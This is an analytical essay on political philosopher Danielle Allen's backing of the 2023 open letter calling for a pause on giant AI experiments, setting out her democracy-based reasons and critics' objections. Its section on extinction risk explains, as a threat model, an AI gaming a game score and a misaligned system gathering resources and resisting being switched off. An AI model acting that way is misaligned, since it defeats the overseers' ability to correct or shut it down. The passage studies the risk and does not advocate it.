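# Danielle Allen's support for the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments

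## What the letter asked for and how Allen came to support it in public

In March 2023 the American political philosopher Danielle Allen signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter urged AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and several of the world's best-known AI researchers. Allen, who studies democracy, defended the letter over the following months, mainly by arguing that democratic institutions needed time to learn how to govern AI.

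GPT-4 is a large language model made by the San Francisco company OpenAI. It learns patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to write, answer questions and produce computer code. The "training" in the letter is this learning phase, which takes huge numbers of specialised chips for the largest models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT, while rival companies were rushing to launch similar products, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The letter is dated 22 March, about a week later. It became news on 29 March, and VOA reported that day that GPT-4's release had prompted the letter.

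Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign. Allen, who ran a university ethics centre at the time, almost certainly saw the text only once it was finished. The signature is therefore good evidence that Allen backed the pause, but much weaker evidence that Allen agreed with any particular sentence. FLI acknowledged that its signatories did not all agree with it "a hundred percent".

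### The text of the letter

FLI's "Pause Giant AI Experiments" argues that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks and that a change this large calls for careful planning. It says this planning is not happening because laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers cannot understand or reliably control. It then asks whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda and falsehoods; whether they should automate away every job, including the fulfilling ones; whether they should build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber, outwit and replace them; and whether they should risk losing control of their civilisation.

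Someone could worry about propaganda or jobs based on what GPT-4 could already do, while the worry about nonhuman minds depends on a forecast about much stronger systems. FLI's next sentence applies to both: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." A reader can accept this claim about who may decide even if they think the forecast is wrong.

The letter also says that laboratories should develop powerful systems only once they have good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence must be stronger for systems with larger potential effects. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. In support, FLI quotes OpenAI's earlier statement that independent review before training might "at some point" become important, and responds, "That point is now."

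The letter's central demand was that all AI laboratories immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It called for the pause to be public, to be verifiable by outsiders, and to cover every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should step in and impose a moratorium.

FLI wanted the laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, and wanted other outside experts to audit the results. Any system that met the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard taken from criminal law. In a footnote, FLI cites the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development as precedent, but those are much less strict, requiring only that a system pose no "unreasonable safety risk".

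Alongside the protocols, developers were to help policymakers build up the public side. FLI's minimum list had seven items:

- regulators with the competence and powers to deal with AI specifically;
- oversight of highly capable systems, and tracking of large concentrations of computing power;
- watermarks and other marks of origin, so that people can tell real material from synthetic and trace leaked models;
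- a working system of audits and certification;
- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical research on AI safety;
- institutions with the resources to handle economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy".

The word "democracy" appears in the letter only in that last parenthesis. Allen's main reason for signing therefore takes up very little of the text, unless the line about unelected leaders counts too, as it probably should.

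Some of the demands were vague. FLI did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work FLI had cited, complained to Reuters about the definition too. FLI answered in its FAQs that the total computation in a training run is a good stand-in for a model's power, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. It also conceded there that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped a pause would gather the political will to start on them.

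The letter called for a step back from the race towards ever-larger models, not "a pause on AI development in general". Companies could keep their existing products on the market and go on refining their current systems, and the Future of Life Institute wanted them to focus on making those systems more accurate, safe and transparent. The institute said the demand affected "a very small pool of actors", the few organisations able to train anything larger than GPT-4.

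Kahn reported this correctly on the first day, but several accounts of Allen's involvement did not. GBH, the Boston public broadcaster that interviewed Allen that week, described the letter as asking for a six-month pause on "all AI development". Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the interview, *Harvard professor says government should pause scary development of AI*, describes the signatories as seeking a pause on the development of artificial intelligence and doesn't mention the GPT-4 threshold. In November, *What is at stake with AI?* (2023), in the student newspaper The Daily Targum, described the pause even more loosely, as one in "technological development". Anyone who knew Allen's position only from these reports would think Allen opposed AI research in general. In the Washington Post, Allen quoted the letter's words about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

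### Allen's work before the letter

Allen trained as a classicist and then as a political scientist, and wrote a first book on punishment in democratic Athens. When the letter came out, Allen was a professor at Harvard and director of its Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics. Allen's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) dates the directorship from 2015 to 2023. Allen had also spent more than a year running for governor of Massachusetts and had written columns for the Washington Post since 2015.

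Two of Allen's other works bear more closely on the pause. From 2017 Allen co-chaired the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' "Our Common Purpose" commission, whose forty members held about fifty listening sessions around the United States and in June 2020 published 31 recommendations for repairing American democracy. In the 2023 book *Justice by Means of Democracy*, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary, Allen argues that protecting political equality is the surest path to a just society, and calls the resulting view "power-sharing liberalism".

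Liberalism here means, in its philosophical sense, a commitment to government founded on rights. Power-sharing liberalism adds that a just society must also give everyone a real share in political power. Allen had introduced the idea to a general audience the summer before in an essay, *Introducing Power-sharing Liberalism* (2022), which opens with a wish to live in a world where elites "don't patronize and condescend to me". On the New York Times podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*, Allen described the aim as a constitutional democracy "where power is genuinely shared", both in political institutions and in other organisations. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Danielle Allen on The Ezra Klein Show* (2023) also records Allen's complaint that other liberals have repeatedly neglected political equality in favour of material redistribution. Allen thinks this is a mistake because taking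 part in shared decisions is itself part of a flourishing life. People may choose not to take part, as long as they have a real chance to.

One example Allen raised with Klein is participatory budgeting, in which a city sets aside part of its budget and residents propose and choose the projects it will pay for. Allen thinks the residents' part in choosing has value of its own, even if a skilled official might choose better projects. Allen also expects it to improve the choice, since people who work on a problem together can find solutions that no single expert would reach. In Hudson's *Danielle Allen and Ezra Klein on A.I. and Deliberative Democracy*, which quotes the interview at length, Allen grants that taking part is hard at present, because people lack the time and the structures are opaque, and calls for a "work-life-civic balance."

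If residents ought to have a say over city spending on a playground, it is hard to see why a handful of AI companies should settle the future of work and public information alone. This is an inference from the theory, but Allen had been writing about AI well before GPT-4. In December 2021 Allen co-wrote the paper "How AI Fails Us" with the economists Daron Acemoglu and E. Glen Weyl and several others. Acemoglu's name is also on the pause letter. Allen's concern with online falsehood goes back further. In 2008, as Digby's Blog recalls in *Untouched by human hands*, Allen tried to trace the anonymous chain emails then attacking Barack Obama, after experts had warned that it could not be done.

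### The signature and the statements that followed

At first, a name on the letter's list of signatories did not prove that the person had signed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates appeared near the top of an early version, though neither had signed. According to Gorrell in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Anthony Aguirre of FLI admitted that the two signatures were fake and said that the institute had tightened its checks. Altman's name then appeared again, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. FLI blamed pranksters who had accessed the list before it was ready, and maintained that it had directly verified the names near the top.

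Allen's signature is one of those. The Future of Life Institute's PDF edition of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 5 May 2023, lists Allen twenty-second among the most prominent signatories, with the Safra Center title, in a list that begins with Bengio and Russell. FLI never specified how far down "near the top" reached, but Allen's own account is better evidence and leaves no reasonable doubt that the signature is real. Allen's Washington Post column, *The next level of AI is approaching. Our democracy isn't ready* (2023), gives doubt about democracy's readiness as the reason for signing. The excerpt in the Genetic Literacy Project's *This advance will increase productivity but also supercharge dislocation* (2023) includes the words "I joined a long list".

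Allen made few public statements in 2023 about the letter and its subject. On 31 March GBH reported the interview Allen gave to its programme *Greater Boston*. Allen discussed misinformation, impersonation and layoffs, and said that governments should come together in a global convention and establish a pause. This differs slightly from the letter, under which governments would step in only if the laboratories failed to act. The Klein interview appeared on 14 April and was mostly about democracy, though part of it covered how citizens might help to steer AI. The column followed on 26 April and is Allen's fullest defence of signing the letter.

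Allen's next public statement came five months later. On 21 September, FLI marked the end of the six months it had asked for by publishing comments from prominent signatories in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Allen welcomed the work public officials had begun and urged them to keep up the pace, but did not call again for a pause. Allen's last statement of the year was a talk at Rutgers University, which the Rutgers Foundation's *How Artificial Intelligence Fails Us* (2023) dates to 15 November. By then Allen had left the Safra Center to direct a new Harvard laboratory for "democracy renovation". The Daily Targum reported that Allen told the audience about signing the letter and credited it with pushing policymakers towards regulation.

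Allen was an early signatory. On 29 March, the day the letter made the news, Kahn counted more than 1,100 names. By 31 March, when GBH named Allen among the signatories, Reuters put the total above 1,800. These early figures are probably too low, because FLI had stopped displaying new names while it checked them. FLI's FAQs, also dated 31 March but updated later, mention over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors.

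The Future of Life Institute reported 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023. The total had passed 30,000 by September, and the counter on the letter's web page stood at 31,810 in 2026. Nearly nine in ten signatories had therefore signed within about six weeks of the letter's publication.

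## Allen's argument that democracy needed time to govern AI

Allen's Washington Post column starts from a complaint about politics: "Tech and democracy are not friends right now." GPT-4 comes into it as one more burden on institutions that Allen thought were already struggling. Together with the GBH and Klein interviews, the column makes an argument of roughly this shape (the numbering is not Allen's):

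1. Social media has weakened one of the brakes that the US Constitution placed on dangerous factions.
2. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like, will bring more misinformation, easier impersonation and job losses.
3. A healthy democracy could govern this technology, but American democracy may not be ready to.
4. A few engineers at a few companies are setting the direction for everyone, and they should not be.
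5. The companies should therefore pause, to give everyone else time to learn what they have built and how to govern it.

Allen's claims about social media, AI's effects and democracy's readiness are empirical, as is the claim that a few engineers are setting the direction, so evidence could show them to be false. Whether those engineers should set the direction is a question about who has the right to decide, which no study of misinformation could settle. Allen's conclusion also depends on an assumption she mostly left unsaid, that a pause could happen and that public institutions would use it well. Most of the letter's critics disputed that assumption.

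### Why democracy might not be ready

The Constitution's designers feared that a group with a shared passion might capture the government and oppress everyone else. James Madison argued that a large country made this harder because such people would live far apart and struggle to find one another. In a passage in AlterNet's *'I'm worried'*, Allen wrote that social media has made it "exceptionally easy for people with extreme views to connect and coordinate", and that they no longer need elected representatives to get a hearing.

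Allen suggested ranked-choice voting as one possible replacement for the lost brake. Voters rank the candidates, and if nobody has a majority, the last-placed candidate drops out and those votes move to each voter's next choice. This gives candidates a reason to court their rivals' supporters, which should put extremists at a disadvantage.

This history is debatable. Partisan newspapers, the telegraph and talk radio helped scattered extremists find each other long before Facebook, and distance did not prevent the Civil War. But Allen's argument holds even if she overrated how well distance restrained extremists. It depends only on American institutions having been under strain before GPT-4 arrived, which few people in 2023 would have disputed.

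Allen's concerns about AI's effects focused mainly on what existing systems could do. Allen told GBH that AI could impersonate anyone with a digital footprint and that the technology sector should expect layoffs. In the column, Allen extended the worry about jobs to lawyers, coders and others who do intellectual work for a living, while granting that productivity would rise. Allen also reproduced a long list of uses that OpenAI prohibits, including malware, weapons development and mass-produced campaign material. The day before the column appeared, the Republican National Committee responded to President Biden's re-election announcement with an advert full of AI-generated pictures of a bleak second term. AlterNet reported that several commentators mocked the advert, but that defenders of democracy feared more convincing fakes.

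The remedy does not match these harms. The letter called for a pause only on systems stronger than GPT-4 and left existing products on the market, so propagandists would have kept their tools and programmers who had lost their jobs would not have been rehired. The best reply, which Allen did not spell out, is that a pause would at least have stopped the problem from growing while governments caught up.

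Allen expected a healthy democracy to put AI to good use, develop defences against people who misuse it, and plan for the economic upheaval. On whether American democracy could manage this, Allen wrote, "I'm worried about the answer to that." The column offers little evidence for this doubt beyond the experience with social media. In the Klein interview, Allen expected the next version of ChatGPT by the end of 2023 and said that governments "can't move fast enough" to collect meaningful public input on such systems. That release date was doubtful even then. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023), Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April, the day before the interview came out, that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time".

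### Who should set the direction

In a passage that Digby's Blog reprints, Allen asks, "What's the hurry?" and then objects to "a few engineers at a small number of labs" steering all of humanity. This objection is Allen's version of the letter's line about unelected tech leaders, and it follows from power-sharing liberalism.

One objection is that engineers have always set the direction of new technology without a public vote, as they did with the smartphone, and that legislatures and courts respond once they can see what has gone wrong. Three members of a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI defended this approach in *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. They argued that civil rights law, consumer protection and product recalls already cover AI, and that officials can develop new tools "as actual, rather than anticipated,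 problems arise".

Allen more or less answers this objection in the column. America took a wait-and-see approach to social media and, in Allen's view, lost a pillar of its institutions as a result. This is a good answer for harms that are hard to reverse, such as a collapse of public trust, but a weaker one for harms that a court can correct afterwards, such as an unfair credit decision.

Klein also worried that people without expertise would end up "gumming up the works" or proposing bad ideas. In the exchange that Hudson quotes, Allen called this a misconception. She said the first job of deliberation is to settle values, meaning what people care about and why, and "you cannot use technocrats to do" that. She gave the example of a citizens' assembly that wants to know what is going on inside AI systems, and technologists who answer that this is impossible with systems of this kind. The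 two sides could then negotiate, and might look for another way to meet the demand or "try to call a halt".

This answers the simplest form of Klein's worry, since nobody is asking randomly chosen citizens to design a neural network. But values and facts are hard to separate in this field. An assembly that cares about both medical progress and stable jobs cannot say much about a pause until someone tells it how likely each outcome is, and the people best placed to judge this often work for AI companies. Wisdom of Crowds' *The People v the Oracle* makes the related argument that if the public chooses the ends and leaves the means to technocrats, those technocrats may come to draw their authority from AI. Allen's version is less open to this problem than a strict division of labour, because the citizens come back to negotiate, though Allen did not say whose view prevails if the negotiation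 fails.

### What Allen wanted done during the pause

Allen wanted "a breather for some collective learning" and had three short-term measures in mind. The first was public investment in third-party audits, in which people independent of a company would examine its models to establish what the models can do and what data they take in. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a model's abilities by testing it, but they can hardly inspect its training data unless the company opens its records, so auditing the data would probably require legal authority as well as funding.

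In July 2023, Klein told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit with a podcast, about having talked to some auditors and being "very far from convinced" that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them. Klein feared "audit-washing", where a model passes a weak test and everyone treats it as safe. Klein wanted more research, money and talent for auditing, which is close to what Allen had asked for.

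Allen also wanted faster work on standards, building on the work of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had published a framework for managing AI risks that January. AEI cited the framework as a reason not to pause, since it showed that institutions were already at work. But the framework had taken several years to produce, which supports Allen's fear that work on standards was moving more slowly than the companies.

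The last of the three measures was compute governance. Allen described it as regulating the "massive amounts of energy" behind the computing power, and compared it to controlling access to uranium. People in AI policy usually use the term to mean controlling chips and machines, with energy use at most helping to show where they are running. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Klein for 80,000 Hours, described this more common version, in which organisations would need a government licence to train very large models and only licensed projects could use the most powerful AI supercomputers.

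Because of this difference, the comparison with uranium fits the usual meaning of compute governance better than Allen's. Nuclear controls are possible largely because uranium is hard to get and enrich, as Klein pointed out. Advanced AI chips are scarce too, but electricity is everywhere, and a regulator cannot tell from a power bill alone whether a data centre is training a model or streaming films. Even for the usual meaning, the comparison is imperfect. Klein noted that everyone had seen from the beginning what nuclear weapons could do, whereas most people did not think of AI as destructive, and that several countries had acquired the bomb anyway.

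Two of these measures were already in FLI's policy brief, published two weeks before the column. *FLI report* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) lists the brief's seven recommendations, which include mandatory third-party audits, regulated access to computing power, national AI agencies and liability for harm. None of them addresses public participation. Allen added that a pause should "strengthen the tools of democracy itself".

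The global convention that Allen proposed on GBH is the least developed part of the plan, because Allen did not say who would call it or how it would enforce a pause. Allen told Klein that gunpowder and nuclear power could also do good or harm, and that the question was how long the world would take to agree on rules that favour the good. Treaties usually take years, so a pause that depended on one would have come too late to provide the quick breather described in the column.

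### The public comment example

Allen's most concrete idea concerned the Commerce Department's recent request for views on regulating AI. She wondered whether the government could use AI tools to make the process "even more robust and meaningful". The request was almost certainly the *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), published on 13 April by the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). It asked which measures could give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe, and NTIA received roughly 1,447 written comments.

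In an ordinary consultation, people and organisations each send in a document, and officials read them. Commenters rarely respond to each other. Officials learn who cared enough to write, but they learn much less about how widely other people share a view or where opponents might agree.

Allen did not name a tool for this purpose but had cited vTaiwan in the Klein interview. vTaiwan is a four-stage consultation process in Taiwan that takes an issue from discussion to legislation. Participants use a platform called Polis to write statements of fewer than 140 characters, which it sends semi-randomly to other participants, who click agree, disagree or pass. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that divide the groups and statements that all the groups support.

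Suppose 1,000 people had answered NTIA's questions this way, and their votes split them into groups of 700 and 300. One statement is that the government should license every large training run, and 90% of the larger group agree but only 10% of the smaller group do. Another is that outside auditors should test models before release, and 65% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group agree. A simple count puts licensing ahead, 66% to 63.5%. Polis's measure of consensus works roughly by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, which gives licensing 0.09 and auditing 0.39. Officials would learn that licensing has majority support overall but would be divisive, while auditing has majority support in both groups.

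Polis does this with fairly ordinary statistics and does not need a model like GPT-4. A language model could help earlier by breaking long letters into short statements for people to vote on. Route Fifty's *AI could shore up democracy* (2023) proposed using AI to summarise public comments, moderate discussions and build consensus.

The same technology can flood a consultation with fake comments. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, recommends letting agencies disregard comments that bots submit fraudulently, and adding safeguards against bias and error when officials use AI to summarise the rest. Better input also has a limited effect if the body receiving it has little power. NTIA could publish an influential report but could not impose binding rules, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023) noted in its comment. Some scholars doubt the whole approach. *AI and Democratic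 Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on deliberation and on choosing citizens by lot.

A bigger problem for Allen's case is that none of this required a pause. Officials could have tried Polis, or GPT-4 itself, while OpenAI kept training models without restriction. By July 2025, governments were beginning to use language models for public engagement, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The example is good evidence that democracies could learn to govern better with AI, but much weaker evidence that the companies had to stop first.

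### Objections to the pause itself

Bill Gates doubted that anyone could organise a pause. According to *'It won't solve the challenges'* (Pringle, 2023), he told Reuters in early April that getting a single group to stop would not solve the problem. He also asked who exactly could stop, whether every country would agree, and why they should. Gates co-founded Microsoft, OpenAI's major investor, but his questions are still fair.

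FLI answered that six months was too short for anyone outside the few leading laboratories to catch up. Allen's global convention also addresses the complaint about a single group, but only by requiring many countries to agree. AEI warned that a halt would help authoritarian rivals such as China, and recalled that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons. That example is a stronger argument against Allen's convention than against a short pause by a few American companies, because a convention would depend on governments keeping their word for years.

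Altman complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Altman agreed with parts of it, and told the same audience that caution and more rigorous safety work were important, according to Fox News. FLI's suggested threshold for computing power partly addresses the complaint about nuance, but not Altman's other point, that OpenAI was building things on top of GPT-4 which raised safety issues the letter had left out. OpenAI had recently announced plugins, for instance, which let the model take actions on a user's behalf. This point is especially awkward for Allen, whose examples were mostly harms from existing systems. The best available reply is that audits and standards would apply to these additions even though the pause did not.

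Some signatories had little hope of a pause either. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk said in June, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause". A demand that nobody expects to succeed can still draw attention to a problem, and FLI said it hoped to channel political will. That defends the letter as campaigning, but Allen's argument was about what people would do with the time, so it depended on a pause actually happening.

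Klein thought a better way to slow AI down was "forcing it to be better". In the 80,000 Hours interview, Klein argued that "We're going to slow you down" is a weak political position, while requiring a company to meet a standard before releasing a product is familiar. Klein's example was a law demanding that companies be able to explain how their systems work, which would slow them down until they could. This is very close to the case Allen had described to Klein in April, in which an assembly wants to know what is going on inside the systems, except that Klein would write that demand into law.

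Klein's approach has the advantage of giving companies a reason to solve the problem, and it ends when they solve it instead of on a fixed date. But somebody has to write the standard and check whether a company meets it, which takes expertise that Allen thought the government lacked. Klein also said flatly that policy does not stay ahead of exponential progress. A pause could in principle have given people time to write good standards, so the two proposals are more compatible than Klein's criticism suggests.

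The hardest objection to answer is that six months was too short. No country could replace a constitutional check on faction in that time. FLI conceded that its governance measures would take longer, and Allen's own experience with the "Our Common Purpose" commission suggests the same. The commission held about fifty listening sessions to produce its June 2020 report, which contained only recommendations.

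In Allen's defence, the letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, and taking time to learn is a more modest aim than rebuilding institutions. Six months is long enough to fund some auditors, run a better consultation and find out which agencies lack the staff to do their jobs. But if the pause was meant to give institutions time to get ready, its end should have depended on their reaching a stated level of readiness, and neither Allen nor the letter specified one.

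## How Allen's reasons differed from the fear of human extinction

Allen's stated reasons for supporting the pause were about democracy, though many people read the letter as a warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Financial Advisor's *The aliens have landed and we created them* gave the signatories the same motive as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. According to the article, they differed from him only in thinking that six months might be long enough to devise an international regulatory framework. This was true of some signatories, but Allen's reasons lead to different conclusions about when a pause should end and who should end it.

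### The argument from extinction

The extinction-risk argument does not require malicious or conscious machines. Developers train large models instead of writing out their rules, so they do not know exactly what goals, if any, a model has picked up. Even a clearly stated goal can go wrong. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives the example of an AI told to maximise its score in a racing game. It drives in circles collecting coins without advancing along the course.

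This is funny in a game, but a far more capable system pursuing a slightly wrong goal in the real world would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal. If it could also out-plan the people trying to correct it, they would not get a second chance to correct it.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) says that people who fear extinction and people who work on AI's existing social harms arguably differ most over whether uncontrollable agents will ever be possible. The first group generally thinks they will be if the technology keeps developing, while the second thinks the probability is negligible for the foreseeable future. But someone can think extinction unlikely and still want to stop developing powerful AI. James Koppel, a software researcher who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that even a 1% chance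 of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to pursue it.

Yudkowsky puts the chance of human extinction from AI close to 100% and refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. In a Time magazine essay at the end of March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to shut down the big computing clusters and be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" in any country that stayed outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war.

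The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagrees with Yudkowsky's position but finds it consistent. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he sets out how people who hold it would answer some obvious questions about a pause. They would say that AI differs from every earlier technology because it could become to humans what humans are to orangutans, that six months is far too short but better than nothing, and that companies can safely build larger systems only once researchers understand AI deeply enough to explain mathematically why it won't do anything bad. Aaronson was "deeply confused" by some of the letter's other signatories, whose answers were less clear.

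In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that many more people could accept than the open letter. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause, so Sam Altman and Bill Gates could both sign it after criticising the letter. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* presents the risk of extinction as an addition to immediate problems such as misinformation.

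Allen does not appear among the signatories displayed with the statement. This is weak evidence about her views, since people leave statements unsigned for many reasons, including never having been asked. Her absence also doesn't follow from her politics, since Audrey Tang, the Taiwanese digital minister whose work Allen and her co-authors had held up as a model in 2021, signed.

Yoshua Bengio signed both documents and combined the two concerns in an essay for the Journal of Democracy, "AI and Catastrophic Risk". According to the summary in the journal's *AI's Democracy Dilemma*, superhuman AI could emerge within a few years, and people must act now to protect "democracy, human rights, and our very existence". Someone who holds Bengio's view can accept both Allen's reason for a pause and Yudkowsky's, because a race to build the strongest system leaves less time to make it safe and gives the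 winner power that voters cannot easily take back.

### Many intelligences and two dangers

Allen had helped write a very different account of AI more than a year before the letter. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) attacks the goal of building autonomous machines that match and then surpass human intelligence in general. Allen was one of seven authors, who say they "disagree on many things", so any one sentence may not reflect her view. But she later defended the paper's main claim herself. In an interview with Gultasli, published as *Prof. Allen*, she called it a flawed premise that human intelligence is one thing that machines can copy and overcome, since human and machine intelligence each come in many varieties.

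The paper gives two main reasons for this. One is that intelligence is largely social. Anatomically modern humans improved their tools very slowly when they lacked institutions for sharing and remembering what they had learned. The other comes from computing theory. A general-purpose computer with unlimited time can in principle carry out any computation, but in limited time, different designs can be vastly better at different tasks. Even recording someone's preferences over every possible course schedule for one university semester could take more space than all the world's computers have. A system that can ask other people and machines for help will therefore usually do better than one working alone.

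This is a good argument against treating intelligence as a single score, but it weakens the extinction-risk argument much less. A system might be dangerous without being the best at everything, if it were very good at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Even if intelligence depends on communication, thousands of copies of a model can communicate too. GPT-4 had also made the paper's claim look weaker by 2023, because a single model could write code, translate and pass professional exams.

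The paper's argument about power doesn't depend on any of this. If engineers measure success by how much a machine does without people, money goes into the machine and only a few people direct it. Siddarth and colleagues point out that in a single year Microsoft invested $1 billion, through OpenAI, to develop GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, with a staff of about 150. They estimate this was roughly as much capital per employee as the Soviet Union's planning agency directed in 1975. They rewrite OpenAI's mission statement as a promise of "universal central planning" that benefits all of humanity.

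They make a similar complaint about research on existential risk. Optimists want a small group to build superhuman AI because it will bring abundance, and pessimists want tight control over it because it might destroy humanity. Either way, they argue, a few people end up in charge. They also find it strange to call for powerful machines that operate independently of humans and then name those machines as the greatest long-term danger. They prefer limited systems that depend on people.

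That disagreement is about what to build and does not imply that a catastrophe is impossible. The authors warn of "dangerous long-term futures". They also praise Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that remain uncertain about their goals and keep checking with humans, though they think the proposal undermines the case for autonomy.

Their alternative is plurality, meaning many kinds of technology that build on one another, complement people and help them take part in decisions. One of their examples is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better than people at this task, and the predictions help medical researchers with work that people still do. Allen's own example in the Gultasli interview is the video-calling service Zoom. Nobody could see across thousands of miles before, so it adds an ability without replacing one.

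In *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, Allen and Weyl (2024) broadened the concern about power into an account of two dangers, which they call collapse and singularity. In a collapse, the information that self-government relies on becomes unusable. Allen told Gultasli that misinformation, deepfakes and the failure of identity systems could all contribute. For example, a citizen might not know whether a candidate really said something, and an agency might not know whether a comment came from a real person.

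"Singularity" usually means a future moment when machine intelligence quickly exceeds human understanding or control. The 2021 paper uses the word in roughly this way when it criticises people who plan their work around such a moment. Allen and Weyl use it for the concentration of power in public or private hands that voters cannot hold to account. They blame the huge investment needed to develop the models and the race between developers. In the interview, Allen added control over data and surveillance. A singularity in this sense could happen with AI no more capable than GPT-4, and even with AI that always obeys its owner.

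Reducing one of these two dangers can worsen the other. Restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies might reduce the number of fakes, but it would give those companies more power. Releasing the models to everyone would spread power but make fakes easier to produce. Pausing work on larger models avoids some of this problem because it holds back the leading companies without giving dangerous tools to anyone new. Allen's 2024 theory therefore fits a pause fairly well, though she published it after she signed the letter.

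### Where the two arguments part

The table sets Allen's position, as it stood in 2023 and early 2024, beside Yudkowsky's, which is the clearest version of the extinction-risk argument.

| | Yudkowsky | Allen |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | AI beyond human control kills everyone | Shared information fails, work is disrupted and a few people gain too much power |
| Purpose of stopping | To prevent anyone from building such a system | To give the public and its institutions time to learn |
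| Reason to start again | A deep, mathematical understanding of why the system is safe | Institutions able to govern AI, though Allen set no test for this |
| Who decides | Governments, guided by what is technically safe | Citizens and their institutions, with advice from experts |

If researchers proved that a new model would always do what its owner wanted, Yudkowsky would lose his main reason to stop, but Allen would keep hers because such a model adds to its owner's power. If Congress had instead set up an expert, well-funded AI agency, and citizens' assemblies had approved its rules, Allen would have most of what she asked for in 2023. Yudkowsky would still want a halt unless the agency's experts had also learned how to control the systems.

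Allen and Yudkowsky would probably also disagree about whether a vote could justify going ahead with a risky technology. Allen would presumably accept the decision of an informed public. Yudkowsky's test is technical, so a majority vote could not satisfy it. He has a strong point, because extinction would also kill the people who voted against the risk and everyone in countries that held no vote. Allen's proposed global convention would include more of those people, but governments could still agree on something reckless.

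Aaronson's questions are harder for Allen than for Yudkowsky. If unready institutions are a good reason to pause AI, they might also have been a good reason to pause social media in 2005, and perhaps many other inventions. Allen might well accept this about social media, given how much damage she thinks it did. But she would then need to explain which technologies a democracy may stop and which it should allow. Yudkowsky has a simple answer, since he thinks no earlier technology could have taken over from its makers. The letter's focus on future, stronger systems also fits his fear better than hers, although he wanted a far longer halt.

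Allen and those who fear human extinction still agree that companies should not settle the matter themselves, and both blame a race that no single company can easily leave. In her column, Allen warned of "unpredictable emergent properties and powers" and referred to research that had found "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in the latest models. That is much closer to the starting point of the extinction-risk argument than anything in the 2021 paper. The letter she signed also explicitly raises the question of whether people should risk losing control of civilisation.

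The Center for AI Safety mentions nuclear war to show how bad the consequences of AI could be, while Allen compared computing power to uranium to show how governments might control it. A person can accept her comparison without expecting AI to kill anyone. None of Allen's statements about the letter rejects the risk of extinction, but they give other reasons for a pause, which would hold however large or small she thought that risk was.

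### Critics who put present harms first

Some of the letter's fiercest critics shared Allen's worries about power. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, which the letter later cited. On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their two co-authors replied that the letter dwelt on imaginary digital minds and ignored harms that companies were already causing. They listed worker exploitation, data taken without permission, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws to make companies open about their systems and training data, and accountable for the results.

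They also objected to how the letter described AI. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which helps a company seeking investment. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* notes that talk of existential risk can also help companies recruit staff and shape regulation in their favour, even when the speakers are sincere. After the Statement on AI Risk, Gebru criticised such warnings for coming from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies".

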